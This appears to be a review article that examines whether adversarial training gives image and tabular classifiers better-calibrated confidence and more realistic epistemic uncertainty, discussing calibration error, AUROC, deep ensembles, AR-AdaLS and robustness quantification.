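# Adversarial robustness and uncertainty estimation: does robust training give models more realistic epistemic uncertainty?

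## Uncertainty, adversarial training, and what "realistic" can mean

Adversarial robustness and uncertainty estimation both concern the reliability of classifiers, the machine-learning models that sort an input such as a photograph into one of several classes. Robustness research aims to keep a classifier's answer correct when someone has tampered slightly with the input. Uncertainty estimation aims to give each answer a number for how likely it is to be wrong, so that a person can step in when the number is high. The question is whether training for robustness also improves these estimates, and in particular whether it makes them more realistic about what the model has had no chance to learn. "Realistic" can mean several things, and the answer may well depend on which meaning is used.

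Most of the classifiers discussed here are neural networks. A network's last step turns its raw scores, called logits, into a probability for each class. The largest probability is the network's confidence in its answer.

### Adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model answer wrongly. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, reprint an example from text in which a model correctly labels a scathing film review negative, but labels it positive once a single "this" becomes "that". In images, the change can be too small for a person to see. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the test allows, as measured by a norm. Under the ℓ∞ norm, a common choice for images, no pixel value may change by more than ε.

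Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average loss L over examples x with labels y, where the loss is a penalty for putting too little probability on the right label. Adversarial training puts a maximum inside that average, as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

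For each training example x, the inner maximization in the formula finds the perturbation δ within the budget that makes the loss as high as possible. The outer minimization chooses weights that keep the average of these worst-case losses low. The inner search starts at a point in the region around x that the budget allows and repeatedly takes small steps in the direction that raises the loss, moving the point back whenever it leaves the region. The resulting input then replaces the original in an ordinary training step.

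The search is not guaranteed to find the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points for each of a handful of test images and found that the final losses were close together. This is decent evidence, though not proof, that other gradient-based attacks won't do much better. Robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack, therefore always refers to the strongest attack tried so far. In 2017, early in the field's development, their own networks reached a robust accuracy of 89% on handwritten digits and 46% on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes.

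The adversarial training formula has no term for uncertainty, so any improvement in the uncertainty estimates is a by-product. Training also produces a single network with one set of weights, which makes epistemic uncertainty harder to measure.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Hüllermeier and Waegeman distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the task itself, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge. More data can remove only the epistemic kind. They illustrate the difference with two questions: how a fair coin will land, and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who knows no Swahili may say fifty-fifty to both, but a dictionary would settle the second question, while no further information would help with the first.

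Whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic depends on the set-up. Suppose two diseases overlap on one blood measurement but separate cleanly when a doctor adds a second. A model that receives only the first measurement faces aleatoric uncertainty where the diseases overlap. Adding the second measurement removes that uncertainty, but the model will probably need more data, so its epistemic uncertainty goes up. In the usual set-up for adversarial examples, the distinction is fairly clear. Any reader can tell that the altered film review is still negative, so its label isn't random, and any uncertainty a model should have about it is mostly epistemic.

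Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that a single network gives class probabilities but no information about how far to trust them, so it captures aleatoric uncertainty but not epistemic uncertainty. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) reports that, apart from the team's own earlier work, research on attacks against uncertainty estimates had used only single deterministic networks. It attributes this to the unpopularity of Bayesian models among people who do adversarial training. A finding that robust training improves uncertainty may therefore be about softmax confidence, meaning the class probabilities of one network, and it is worth checking which kind of uncertainty was measured.

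Estimating the epistemic part takes several predictions for the same input, and researchers have three standard ways to produce them. A deep ensemble consists of several networks, often five, trained separately from different random starting weights; the user averages their predictions and measures their disagreement. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed setting. Nobody can compute that distribution exactly for a network of useful size, so practitioners sample from an approximation. Monte Carlo dropout takes the least computation of the three. Dropout switches off a random fraction of a network's units at each training step, and leaving it on at prediction time makes repeated passes of the same input give slightly different predictions.

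These methods differ a good deal in quality. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) rates deep ensembles at or near the top, because separately trained networks settle on distinct solutions. Monte Carlo dropout and the common Bayesian approximations stay close to a single solution, so they tend to understate epistemic uncertainty. This is especially true of dropout on inputs far from the training data.

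### Predictive entropy and mutual information

Several predictions still have to become one number. The standard recipe uses entropy, $H[p] = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when every class has the same share. Take M ensemble members with predictions $p_1, \dots, p_M$ and call their average $\bar p$. Then

$$\underbrace{H[\bar p]}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H[p_m]}_{\text{aleatoric}} \;+\; \underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

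The left-hand side is the predictive entropy. The last term, I, is the mutual information, which in practice one computes by subtracting the average entropy of the members from the predictive entropy. The mutual information is zero when all members give the same probabilities and rises as they diverge.

Suppose two members face a two-class problem and predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), which has a predictive entropy of 0.693 nats (the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms). Each member's own entropy is only 0.325, so the mutual information is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. If both members instead predict (0.5, 0.5), the average and the predictive entropy are the same, but each member's own entropy is also 0.693, so the mutual information is 0. Mutual information therefore distinguishes confident disagreement (like the Swahili word) from agreement on fifty-fifty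 (like the coin).

Smith and Gal (2018) point out in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* that a detector based on predictive entropy will flag harmless ambiguous images. A scrawled digit that could be a 1 or a 7, for example, has high predictive entropy but low mutual information. They also note that mutual information can never exceed predictive entropy, because neither term on the right of the formula can be negative. So if the averaged prediction is confident, mutual information must be low, even if the prediction is wrong.

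Mutual information has other weaknesses as a measure of lack of knowledge. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, argue that complete ignorance should get the highest score but doesn't. A model that treats every probability of a class between 0 and 1 as equally plausible gets 0.193 nats, while an ensemble with half its members certain of one class and half certain of the other gets 0.693. Mutual information measures how much the members disagree, which is related to ignorance but not the same thing.

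Another criticism from the same line of work is that mutual information changes when the members' predictions all shift by the same amount along the probability scale. Two members that assign a class probabilities of 0.8 and 1.0 have a mutual information of 0.075 nats, which falls to 0.021 nats if the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.7. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (2022) reports that adversarially trained networks tend to be less confident than standard ones. An ensemble of robust networks could therefore have much lower mutual information than an ensemble of standard networks, even if the members of each differ by the same number of percentage points.

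One alternative is to use the variance of the members' probabilities for each class, which the slide leaves unchanged. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) adopts this measure and describes it as free of the problems above. That seems too generous in the case of complete ignorance, where the variance is 1/12, compared with 1/4 for the ensemble whose members are certain of opposite answers. Hüllermeier and Waegeman had already pointed out that a uniform spread does not maximise variance.

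*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) takes a more relaxed position and treats the dispute as one about how to score predictions. A form of cross-entropy, the logarithmic loss that most classifiers train on, leads to mutual information, and squared error leads to variance. On the logarithmic scale, probabilities of 0.8 and 1.0 are further apart than 0.5 and 0.7, because that scale stretches the region near certainty. This account seems correct, if incomplete. A comparison between standard and robust ensembles could therefore come out differently under the two measures, so a result in only one of them is weaker evidence than it looks.

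### Three tests of "realistic"

The most common test is calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the observed rate of being right. Of all the answers that a model gives with 90% confidence, about 90% should be correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts N predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin b by the number of predictions $n_b$ in it:

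$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\,\text{accuracy}(b) - \text{confidence}(b)\,\big|$$

If a bin holds 200 of 1,000 predictions, with an average confidence of 0.9, and 160 of them are right, it adds 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.8) = 0.02 to the total.

Calibration became a standard concern after *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that miscalibration had worsened even as networks made fewer mistakes. The paper also found a simple fix, temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one constant chosen on held-out data. Gillis and Trappenberg note that more recent architectures are often better calibrated from the start, so over-confidence in a 2017 network is weak evidence of over-confidence in a current one. Small differences in ECE also deserve some suspicion, because *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) shows that changing only the number of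 bins can reverse the order of two models.

Another test is whether a model's uncertainty is higher on its errors than on its correct answers. This matters for selective classification, in which a model declines to answer when its uncertainty exceeds a threshold. If a model answers 80 of 100 inputs and gets 4 of those wrong, its coverage is 80% and its selective risk, the error rate among the answers it gave, is 5%. To avoid depending on one threshold, researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). As *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) explains, the AUROC here is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect ranking gives 100%.

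AUROC ignores how many errors a model makes, so a classifier that is wrong 5% of the time can have the same AUROC as one that is wrong 40% of the time, even though they are not equally safe. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) proposes a replacement that averages, over thresholds, the share of all inputs that the model both accepts and gets wrong (4% in the example above). Using this metric instead substantially changed the ranking of methods on five of the paper's six datasets. The choice of metric matters when comparing standard and robust networks because they usually differ in accuracy.

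The remaining test is whether uncertainty grows where the model lacks data. Researchers show a network out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs of a kind absent from its training data. They often train on CIFAR-10, for example, and then test on photographs of house numbers. The metric is again AUROC, which here is the chance that an unfamiliar input gets higher uncertainty than a familiar one. Of the three tests, only this one targets epistemic uncertainty specifically, because a single network with no epistemic measure can do well on calibration and ranking.

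Passing one of these tests guarantees little about the others. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) gives the example of a classifier that always reports a confidence of 0.5 on a task with two equally common classes. It is right half the time, so it is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0. But it assigns the same uncertainty to right and wrong answers, so its AUROC is 50%, no better than guessing.

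A classifier can also rank its answers perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Suppose it gets 80 answers out of 100 right, with a confidence of 0.99 on every right answer and 0.98 on every wrong one. Its AUROC is 100%, but its average confidence is 0.988 against an accuracy of 0.8, which gives an ECE of about 0.19 with ten equal bins. Temperature scaling could bring the average down to 0.8 without changing the order of the answers. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, show that rescaling confidence rarely changes the ranking, so it does little for a selective classifier, however much it helps calibration. The same could be true of adversarial training. If it only lowers confidence on all answers without changing their order, an over-confident network will look better calibrated, but its errors will be just as hard to pick out.

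A model can also do well on both calibration and ranking and still fail far from its training data. Suppose a task has a single measurement x, the probability of the positive class follows the curve $1/(1+e^{-x})$, and all the training data lie between −3 and 3. A model that learns this curve exactly is perfectly calibrated within that range. Its confidence also ranks errors as well as any score computed from x could, since errors are most common near x = 0, where its confidence is lowest. At x = 10, far outside the training range, its confidence is 99.995%. An ensemble wouldn't help much, because members with slightly different slopes would all be nearly certain there. The curve may continue that way, but the training data don't support such confidence.

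Researchers can also run each test on clean or attacked inputs, and good results on clean inputs may not carry over to attacked ones. A network with an ECE near zero on ordinary photographs may still assign 95% confidence to wrong answers on perturbed copies.

### Four views

Researchers have given or suggested four different accounts of how robustness and uncertainty relate.

- Robust training makes confidence more trustworthy, because the inputs that are easiest to attack also tend to get poorly calibrated predictions, as Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, found.
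- Robustness and uncertainty are separate properties, since one concerns how much error in the model a prediction could withstand and the other how much error there is, a distinction that Detavernier and De Bock (2025), in *Robustness and uncertainty*, draw for individual predictions.
- The dependence runs the other way, and good epistemic uncertainty would itself bring robustness, because adversarial examples may lie away from natural data, as Smith and Gal hypothesise, and a model whose uncertainty rose there could decline to answer.
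- Worst-case training is already a kind of uncertainty quantification, because the maximum in the formula of Mądry and colleagues guards against a whole set of possible inputs or, on a broader reading that goes by the name of distributional robustness, against a whole set of possible data distributions.

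## The case that adversarial training makes confidence more trustworthy

The ordinary training loss depends only on the network's predictions at the training examples, so the network can give "cat" 99% on one photograph and "dog" 99% on a copy that no person could tell apart from it. At most one of those confidences can be justified. Adversarial training penalises such jumps. If a network has to give nearly the same answer everywhere around each training example, its confidence can only change gradually from one class to the next. Inputs near the boundary between two classes, where errors are common, should then get intermediate confidence.

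### Smoothing predictions in deep ensembles

Deep ensembles originally came with adversarial training as part of the recipe. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed training each member on adversarial examples as well as ordinary ones, in order to smooth its predictions. Their version is milder than the search that Mądry and colleagues later used, because it takes a single step:

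$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Each pixel of the input x moves up or down by ε, whichever raises the loss, to produce x′. The network then trains on the sum of its losses on x and x′. The recommended ε is 1% of the input's range, about a third of the usual 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

Smoothing in all directions would be better still, but a digit image of 28 by 28 pixels has $2^{784}$ possible patterns of raised and lowered pixels. A random pattern may leave the loss almost unchanged, so training on it may smooth very little. The sign of the gradient gives a pattern that raises the loss.

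To check this reasoning, the team compared adversarial steps with random ones. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the adversarial steps gave better accuracy, logarithmic loss and Brier scores (the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the right answer) at every ensemble size, and two other network designs gave similar results. But logarithmic loss and the Brier score also improve when a network makes fewer mistakes, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from better calibration.

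The other comparisons were less encouraging. On photographs of house numbers, adversarial training helped a single network slightly, but the benefit shrank as the ensemble grew, apparently because averaging several networks provides much of the same smoothing. On ten regression tasks, in which the network predicts a number and a margin of error, adversarial training made little difference to most results but clearly hurt one. On data about ship propulsion, it raised a single network's logarithmic loss (lower is better) from −5.65 to −4.08. The team lacked the computing power to test adversarial training on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes.

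Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained ensembles on digits and tested them on images of letters, which were absent from the training data. Predictive entropy rose slightly faster with ensemble size when the members had trained adversarially. This result, which they read off histograms, supports the view only weakly. Predictive entropy also measures total uncertainty, so the faster rise could mean that the members disagreed more about letters or that each member made less confident predictions.

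In the reviews published by NIPS (2017), which accepted the paper, one reviewer called adversarial training its weakest part and asked how smoothness was supposed to produce calibration. The reviewer also asked whether simpler ways of varying the training images, such as random cropping, would work as well. The objection about smoothness seems right, because a network that reports 95% confidence throughout a neighbourhood where it is right 80% of the time is smooth but still over-confident.

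Adversarial training doesn't seem to have remained part of deep ensembles in later comparisons. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues marked it as optional, and the regression results they reported as "deep ensembles" came from networks trained without it. They concluded that using ensembles of five networks improved uncertainty estimates in every case, while adversarial training helped on some datasets and metrics. When Qin and colleagues later compared against deep ensembles, they trained the networks in the ordinary way.

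### Easily flipped inputs and poor calibration

Qin and colleagues provided some of the missing evidence linking smoothness to calibration. They used ordinarily trained networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet, with accuracies of 91.4%, 79.2% and 77.7%. For each unaltered test image, they estimated the smallest change that would flip the network's answer, measured by the ℓ2 norm (the straight-line distance between two images). They then sorted the images by this distance into ten equal groups and computed accuracy, average confidence and ECE for each.

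Accuracy and confidence both rose with the distance. Confidence exceeded accuracy in every group, most of all among the images that were easiest to flip, and the ECE was close to zero in the most robust groups. On ImageNet, however, the most easily flipped tenth of the images was relatively well calibrated. Qin and colleagues suggest that a larger training set and less overfitting may explain this, but they did not test it.

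Part of this correlation follows from arithmetic. If a network is right on 99.9% of a group of images, its average confidence on them can exceed its accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. Over-confidence can be large only on images that the network often gets wrong, and these tend to lie near a class boundary, where answers are easy to flip. Almost any over-confident network would therefore show a similar correlation.

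Across five independent training runs of the same network, predictions also varied much more for easily flipped images than for robust ones, on all three datasets. Five such runs amount to a deep ensemble, so the images easiest to attack tend to be those on which equally good networks disagree, which is a sign of epistemic uncertainty.

Qin and colleagues used the correlation to design a training method called AR-AdaLS. It extends label smoothing, which discourages extreme confidence by setting the target for the correct class slightly below the usual 100% and spreading the remainder over all classes. AR-AdaLS softens labels more for images whose predicted class is easier to change with an adversarial perturbation, whereas ordinary label smoothing softens every label equally.

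It sorts the training images and a separate validation set into ten groups by how easily their answers flip. Each group r has its own target $q_r$ for the correct class, which starts at 1. After each pass through the training data, the method compares the network's average confidence with its accuracy on the matching validation group and updates the target:

$$q_r \leftarrow q_r - \alpha\,\big(\text{confidence}_r - \text{accuracy}_r\big)$$

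With α = 0.005, a value used on CIFAR-10, each pass lowers the target by 0.001 for a group whose confidence exceeds its accuracy by 0.2. The target stops falling once confidence matches accuracy, and rises if the network becomes under-confident. The network's own confidence would not help sort the training images, because after training it is close to 100% on nearly all of them.

The table gives the resulting ECE. The "Corrupted" values are averages over many types of corruption applied to the test images, such as noise, blur and weather effects.

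| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, corrupted | ImageNet, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.025 | 0.061 | 0.167 | 0.107 |
| Label smoothing | 0.011 | 0.028 | 0.101 | 0.081 |
| Adaptive smoothing, one group | 0.012 | 0.027 | 0.096 | 0.080 |
| AR-AdaLS, ten groups | 0.006 | 0.023 | 0.064 | 0.069 |
| Ensemble of ordinary networks | 0.009 | 0.022 | 0.065 | 0.042 |
| Adversarial training with softened labels | 0.024 | 0.080 | – | – |

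The methods with one group and with ten are otherwise the same, so comparing them shows the effect of sorting. Sorting cut the ECE by roughly half on clean CIFAR-10 and a third on corrupted CIFAR-10, but helped less on the other two datasets. AR-AdaLS barely changed accuracy. A single network trained this way was about as well calibrated as an ensemble of ordinary networks, except on corrupted ImageNet, where the ensemble was clearly better.

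When the two approaches are combined, averaging networks that disagree lowers confidence. This corrects over-confidence, but if the networks are already well calibrated, it makes the combined prediction under-confident. Qin and colleagues avoided this by setting the targets from the ensemble's average confidence instead of each member's own. They reached an ECE of 0.044 on corrupted CIFAR-10 and 0.040 on corrupted ImageNet, the best results on both.

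AR-AdaLS also made unfamiliar inputs easier to detect. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-100, the AUROC for telling the two datasets apart was 88.5% with AR-AdaLS and 83.2% with ordinary label smoothing.

These results all concern differences between inputs in networks that had no adversarial training. AR-AdaLS trains on unaltered images and uses attacks only to decide how much to soften each label. The results are therefore compatible with adversarial training having no effect on calibration, or harming it.

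The last row of the table is the only direct test in the paper. The method trains on adversarial examples whose labels specify lower confidence. Its ECE was barely better than ordinary training's on CIFAR-10 and worse on CIFAR-100, even though Qin and colleagues had chosen a small perturbation budget because it helped calibration. This is one variant on two datasets, so it can't settle much, but it fits poorly with the summary in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, which says the work found that "adversarial models have better calibration properties".

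### Robust networks beside ordinary ones

*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* tests the effect of adversarial training itself, on a much larger scale. It compares each of 71 robust networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with a network of the same architecture that had no adversarial training. The tests use clean images and two attacks. The first is a gradient attack of the kind used in adversarial training. The second, Squares, makes random changes within the budget until the network's answer changes. It doesn't use the gradient, so it is unlike the attacks used to train most of the robust networks.

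The paper defines over-confidence as the average confidence on wrong answers. The robust networks were less over-confident than ordinary ones on clean images, on corrupted images and under both attacks. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks were highly confident whether they were right or wrong.

The robust networks were less confident on right answers too, and could even have overshot into under-confidence, so this measure can't show whether their errors are easier to pick out. For that the paper reports AUROC, here for two pairs of CIFAR-10 networks:

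| Network | Clean | Gradient attack | Squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 89.6% | 9.4% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-18, robust | 85.2% | 95.9% | 97.3% |
| Wide ResNet-28-10, ordinary | 93.3% | 27.8% | 90.8% |
| Wide ResNet-28-10, robust | 88.5% | 96.4% | 98.2% |

Under the gradient attack, an ordinary network's confidence has an AUROC of 9.4%. A wrong answer gets higher confidence than a right one about nine times in ten, so accepting only confident answers would mostly select errors. Under the same attack, the robust networks still rank right answers above wrong ones almost perfectly. This large effect is the best evidence for the view that adversarial training makes confidence more trustworthy.

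Surprisingly, though, the robust networks' confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better under attack than on clean images. This is probably because attacks change which errors a network makes. Errors on clean images include photographs that the network misreads badly and confidently. An attack adds many errors on images that were already close to a class boundary. Because a robust network's predictions change gradually as the image changes, a small perturbation moves these images only just across the boundary, and the network gives the wrong answer with low confidence. Squares probably exaggerates this effect because it stops as soon as the answer changes.

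AUROC doesn't measure how many errors a network makes, and the robust networks still make many under attack. The robust Wide ResNet in the table gets 89.7% of clean images right but only 59.5% under a strong combination of attacks. Its ordinary counterpart falls from 95.1% to zero. A user who rejects low-confidence answers from the robust network would catch most of the mistakes but would have to reject many images.

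The paper also tests whether confidence can reveal attacks, by comparing confidence in correct answers on clean images with confidence in wrong answers on attacked ones. A simple confidence threshold detects the gradient attacks on robust networks but fails completely on ordinary ones. It detects some of the Squares attacks on both kinds of network, and works almost as well on the ordinary ones.

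From this the researchers infer that robust networks overfit to the attacks used in their training. They conclude that ordinary and robust networks are equally able to pick out wrong answers on clean images, common corruptions and Squares. For Squares, the table suggests a better result for robust networks than that, and elsewhere in the paper the researchers say robust networks have an advantage there. The evidence on clean images is more consistent and, if anything, favours ordinary training. Both ordinary networks in the table have the higher AUROC on clean images, and the ordinary network also ranked its errors best on clean ImageNet images. Robust networks were worse at ranking their errors under corruptions that change an image's colours, such as fog, brightness and contrast.

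The ImageNet results do not fit the overfitting explanation very well. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 11% of images correctly under Squares, while robust versions classified between 42% and 57% correctly. But on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ordinary networks were often more accurate than robust ones under Squares. The researchers had few robust ImageNet networks and decline to generalise from them.

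The method a network uses to shrink its internal image maps also affects the results. On clean images, the robust ResNet-18 in the table, which uses the standard method, had an AUROC of 85.2%. A robust ResNet-18 with a better method had 89.0%, almost as high as the ordinary network's 89.6%. Some of the difference in confidence between robust and ordinary networks may also come from the data, because some robust networks trained on extra data that their ordinary counterparts did not use. In one pair, the robust network is more accurate even on clean images, 91.1% against 87.9%, the reverse of the usual pattern.

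### What happens to calibration error

The headline calibration figures in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* are a mean ECE of 0.67 for ordinary networks and 0.19 for robust ones on clean CIFAR-10 images, but 0.67 can't be an ECE in the usual sense. Confidence can't exceed 1, so in any bin where a network is over-confident, the gap between confidence and accuracy is at most the share of wrong answers in that bin. Averaged over all bins, over-confidence can't contribute more to the ECE than the network's error rate. Almost all of the ordinary networks were right on at least 85% of clean images, which caps the contribution at 0.15 for those networks. The rest would have to come from extreme under-confidence, but the paper shows that ordinary networks are highly confident.

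One possible explanation is the paper's formula, which raises each gap to a power p before averaging and takes the p-th root at the end. With p = 1 this is the usual ECE, but as p grows the largest gap dominates. Suppose 99% of predictions have a gap of 0.02 and the remaining 1% have a gap of 0.7. The usual ECE is 0.027, while a very large p gives a result close to 0.7. The paper gives neither its value of p nor its bins, so a large p is only a guess, and 0.67 and 0.19 can't be reliably compared with ECEs from other work. The advantage disappears on CIFAR-100, where the same measure gives 0.31 for ordinary networks and 0.30 for robust ones on clean images, and 0.22 and 0.23, respectively, under the gradient attack.

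A workshop version of *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* concluded that adversarial training "provides better calibrated models". The later version says instead that the models are less over-confident, and adds that they are not always better calibrated than ordinary ones, especially on clean data.

*On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) offers better evidence on calibration because it uses the usual ECE, with 15 bins. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, an ordinary network had an ECE of 0.166, compared with 0.105 for a network trained against ℓ2-bounded perturbations and 0.108 for one trained against ℓ∞-bounded perturbations. The ECE tended to fall as the training budget grew, as one would expect if adversarial training caused the improvement.

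Temperature scaling reduced the two robust networks' calibration error further, to 0.058 and 0.067, and they remained substantially better calibrated than the ordinary network after scaling. So adversarial training probably does more here than lower all confidences by a common factor. Some of the gain may still come from accuracy, because the ℓ2 network had the highest accuracy on corrupted images in this comparison, and a network that makes fewer errors has less room to be over-confident.

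Label smoothing improves calibration about as much as adversarial training and takes far less computation. In experiments by Qin and colleagues, plain label smoothing reduced the ECE on corrupted CIFAR-10 from 0.167 to 0.101. The comparison is loose because the networks differ, but it suggests that a user who only wants better calibration on corrupted photographs has little reason to use adversarial training.

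The most recent and broadest comparison, *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), found that adversarial training made calibration worse across a diverse set of models. It had first compared robust and ordinary networks using only ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and Wide ResNet-50-2, which are similar to the architectures in the 2022 study. That test confirmed the earlier finding that robust networks were better calibrated, with a mean ECE of 0.088 against 0.272 for ordinary ones.

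The figure of 0.272 suggests why the choice of models matters so much. An ordinary ResNet-50 that gets 76% of ImageNet images right could be over-confident by at most 0.24, and only if it reported 100% confidence on every image. Because 0.272 is higher than that, some of the ordinary networks in the smaller comparison were probably under-confident, perhaps because of their training. If so, the robust networks' lower ECE in that comparison has little to do with reducing over-confidence.

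## The case that robustness and uncertainty are separate properties

If adversarial training improves calibration in one set of networks and worsens it in another, robustness and uncertainty may be separate properties. Robustness is how much an input must change before the prediction flips, while uncertainty is how likely the prediction is to be wrong. Classifiers that do well on one and badly on the other are easy to construct.

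### Two constructed classifiers

Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of cat and dog photographs, and each carries a faint pattern that raises or lowers certain pixels by 1/255. Raised pixels usually mean a cat and lowered pixels a dog. The pattern matches the animal 99% of the time in photographs with a white border and 70% of the time in those with a black border, and half the photographs have each border. A classifier that uses only the pattern and the border, and reports 99% or 70% confidence accordingly, is perfectly calibrated. Its AUROC for ranking errors is 78%, the highest these two cues allow.

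This classifier also has zero robust accuracy, because an attacker with a budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual 8/255, can reverse the pattern in any photograph. The border still looks the same after the attack, so the average confidence stays at 84.5% even though every answer is wrong.

A different classifier labels a photograph "cat" when its average brightness is above 0.5 (on a scale from 0 to 1) and "dog" otherwise, always with 99% confidence. Suppose no photograph has an average between 0.4 and 0.6, and the classifier is right 60% of the time. Changing every pixel by at most 8/255 moves the average by at most about 0.03, so the output is constant throughout each photograph's ε-ball, the set of inputs within the budget. Robust accuracy therefore equals ordinary accuracy, but the ECE is 0.39 and the AUROC is 50%.

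(The gap in brightness is necessary. A classifier with a constant output in the ball around every possible image would have to give all images the same answer, because neighbouring balls overlap.)

So neither property implies the other. This conclusion is fairly weak, because the two could still go together in networks people actually train, and the correlation Qin and colleagues found suggests that they often do.

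Even when the only concern is changes to the input, the distance to the nearest input with a different prediction does not determine how likely the prediction is to change. Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, show that this distance is not a valid measure of robustness to natural changes, because the nearest such input may lie in a direction that ordinary noise almost never takes. They instead estimate the probability that a realistic change will flip the prediction.

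### Perturbing the model instead of the input

The most developed argument that robustness and uncertainty are separate uses a different kind of robustness, in which the input stays fixed and the model changes. The idea goes back to *Global Sensitivity Analysis for MAP Inference in Graphical Models* (De Bock, de Campos and Antonucci, 2014), which examines how imprecise a model's probabilities can be before its most probable answer changes.

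De Bock and colleagues' introductory example uses three probabilities and can be restated with a commuter, who drives with probability 0.45 and is late with probability 0.2 when driving and 0.9 otherwise. The most probable combination is not driving and being late (0.495), and the next is driving and being on time (0.36). Changing any one or two of the three probabilities by 0.06 does not change this order. But if all three move by 0.05 in the least favourable directions, the two combinations tie at 0.425. This threshold of 0.05 is the robustness of the answer. De Bock and colleagues computed such thresholds for predictions of facial muscle movements in photographs and for several public datasets, and found that robust predictions were correct much more often.

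De Campos and co-authors extended the method to more types of model between 2017 and 2020, according to a talk by De Bock (2025), *Robustness Quantification*. Detavernier and De Bock (2025) later named the method in *Robustness quantification* and gave a formula for any generative classifier with discrete features. A generative classifier learns a joint probability p(c, f) for each class c and combination of features f, and predicts the class with the highest value.

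Suppose someone replaces a share η of the learned distribution p with an arbitrary distribution q, giving (1 − η)p + ηq. The worst q puts all its probability on the runner-up class together with the features at hand. If Δ is the gap between the joint probabilities of the predicted class and the runner-up, the two classes tie when (1 − η)Δ = η. The smallest share that can undo the prediction is therefore

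$$\eta^* = \frac{\Delta}{1+\Delta}$$

Suppose a patient's features have a probability of 0.1 and the model assigns probabilities of 80% and 20% to two diagnoses. The joint probabilities are 0.08 and 0.02, so Δ = 0.06 and η* is about 0.057. If another patient's features have a probability of only 0.001 but the diagnoses get the same percentages, η* is about 0.0006. The model is equally confident about both patients, but its prediction for the unusual one is almost a hundred times less robust.

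This measure is called global because it perturbs the whole joint distribution. The local measure is specific to the type of model. For a naive Bayes classifier, which treats features as independent within each class, it perturbs the probabilities of the classes and of each feature separately, so every perturbed model is still a naive Bayes classifier. With t = η/(1 − η), the prediction flips once t is large enough that

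$$\max_{c \neq \hat c}\;\big(p(c)+t\big)\prod_i \big(p(f_i\mid c)+t\big) \;=\; p(\hat c, f)$$

where ĉ is the predicted class. The left-hand side rises steadily with t, so a computer can find the solution by repeatedly halving an interval.

### Ranking predictions by robustness and uncertainty

In December 2025, Detavernier and De Bock tested whether these measures and the usual uncertainty measures complement each other. They trained naive Bayes classifiers on 14 public datasets, including medical records, credit applications and student results. They dropped continuous features and records with missing values. For most datasets, they trained on a random 60% of the data and tested on the rest.

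Each measure ranks the test predictions from least to most reliable. Rejecting them in that order and recording the accuracy of the remainder at each step gives an accuracy-rejection curve. The area under the curve is the average accuracy over all rejection rates, so a larger area is better. The combined measure is a weighted average of each prediction's ranks under two measures, with the weight that gave the largest area on the training data.

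The table gives the area for six of the datasets. The uncertainty measure is the entropy of the classifier's own class probabilities.

| Dataset | Entropy | Global robustness | Entropy + global | Local robustness | Entropy + local |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.9968 | 0.9961 | 0.9978 | 0.9962 | 0.9974 |
| Solar flares (large) | 0.8603 | 0.8693 | 0.8836 | 0.8926 | 0.8874 |
| Students, Portuguese | 0.8898 | 0.8952 | 0.9067 | 0.9276 | 0.9093 |
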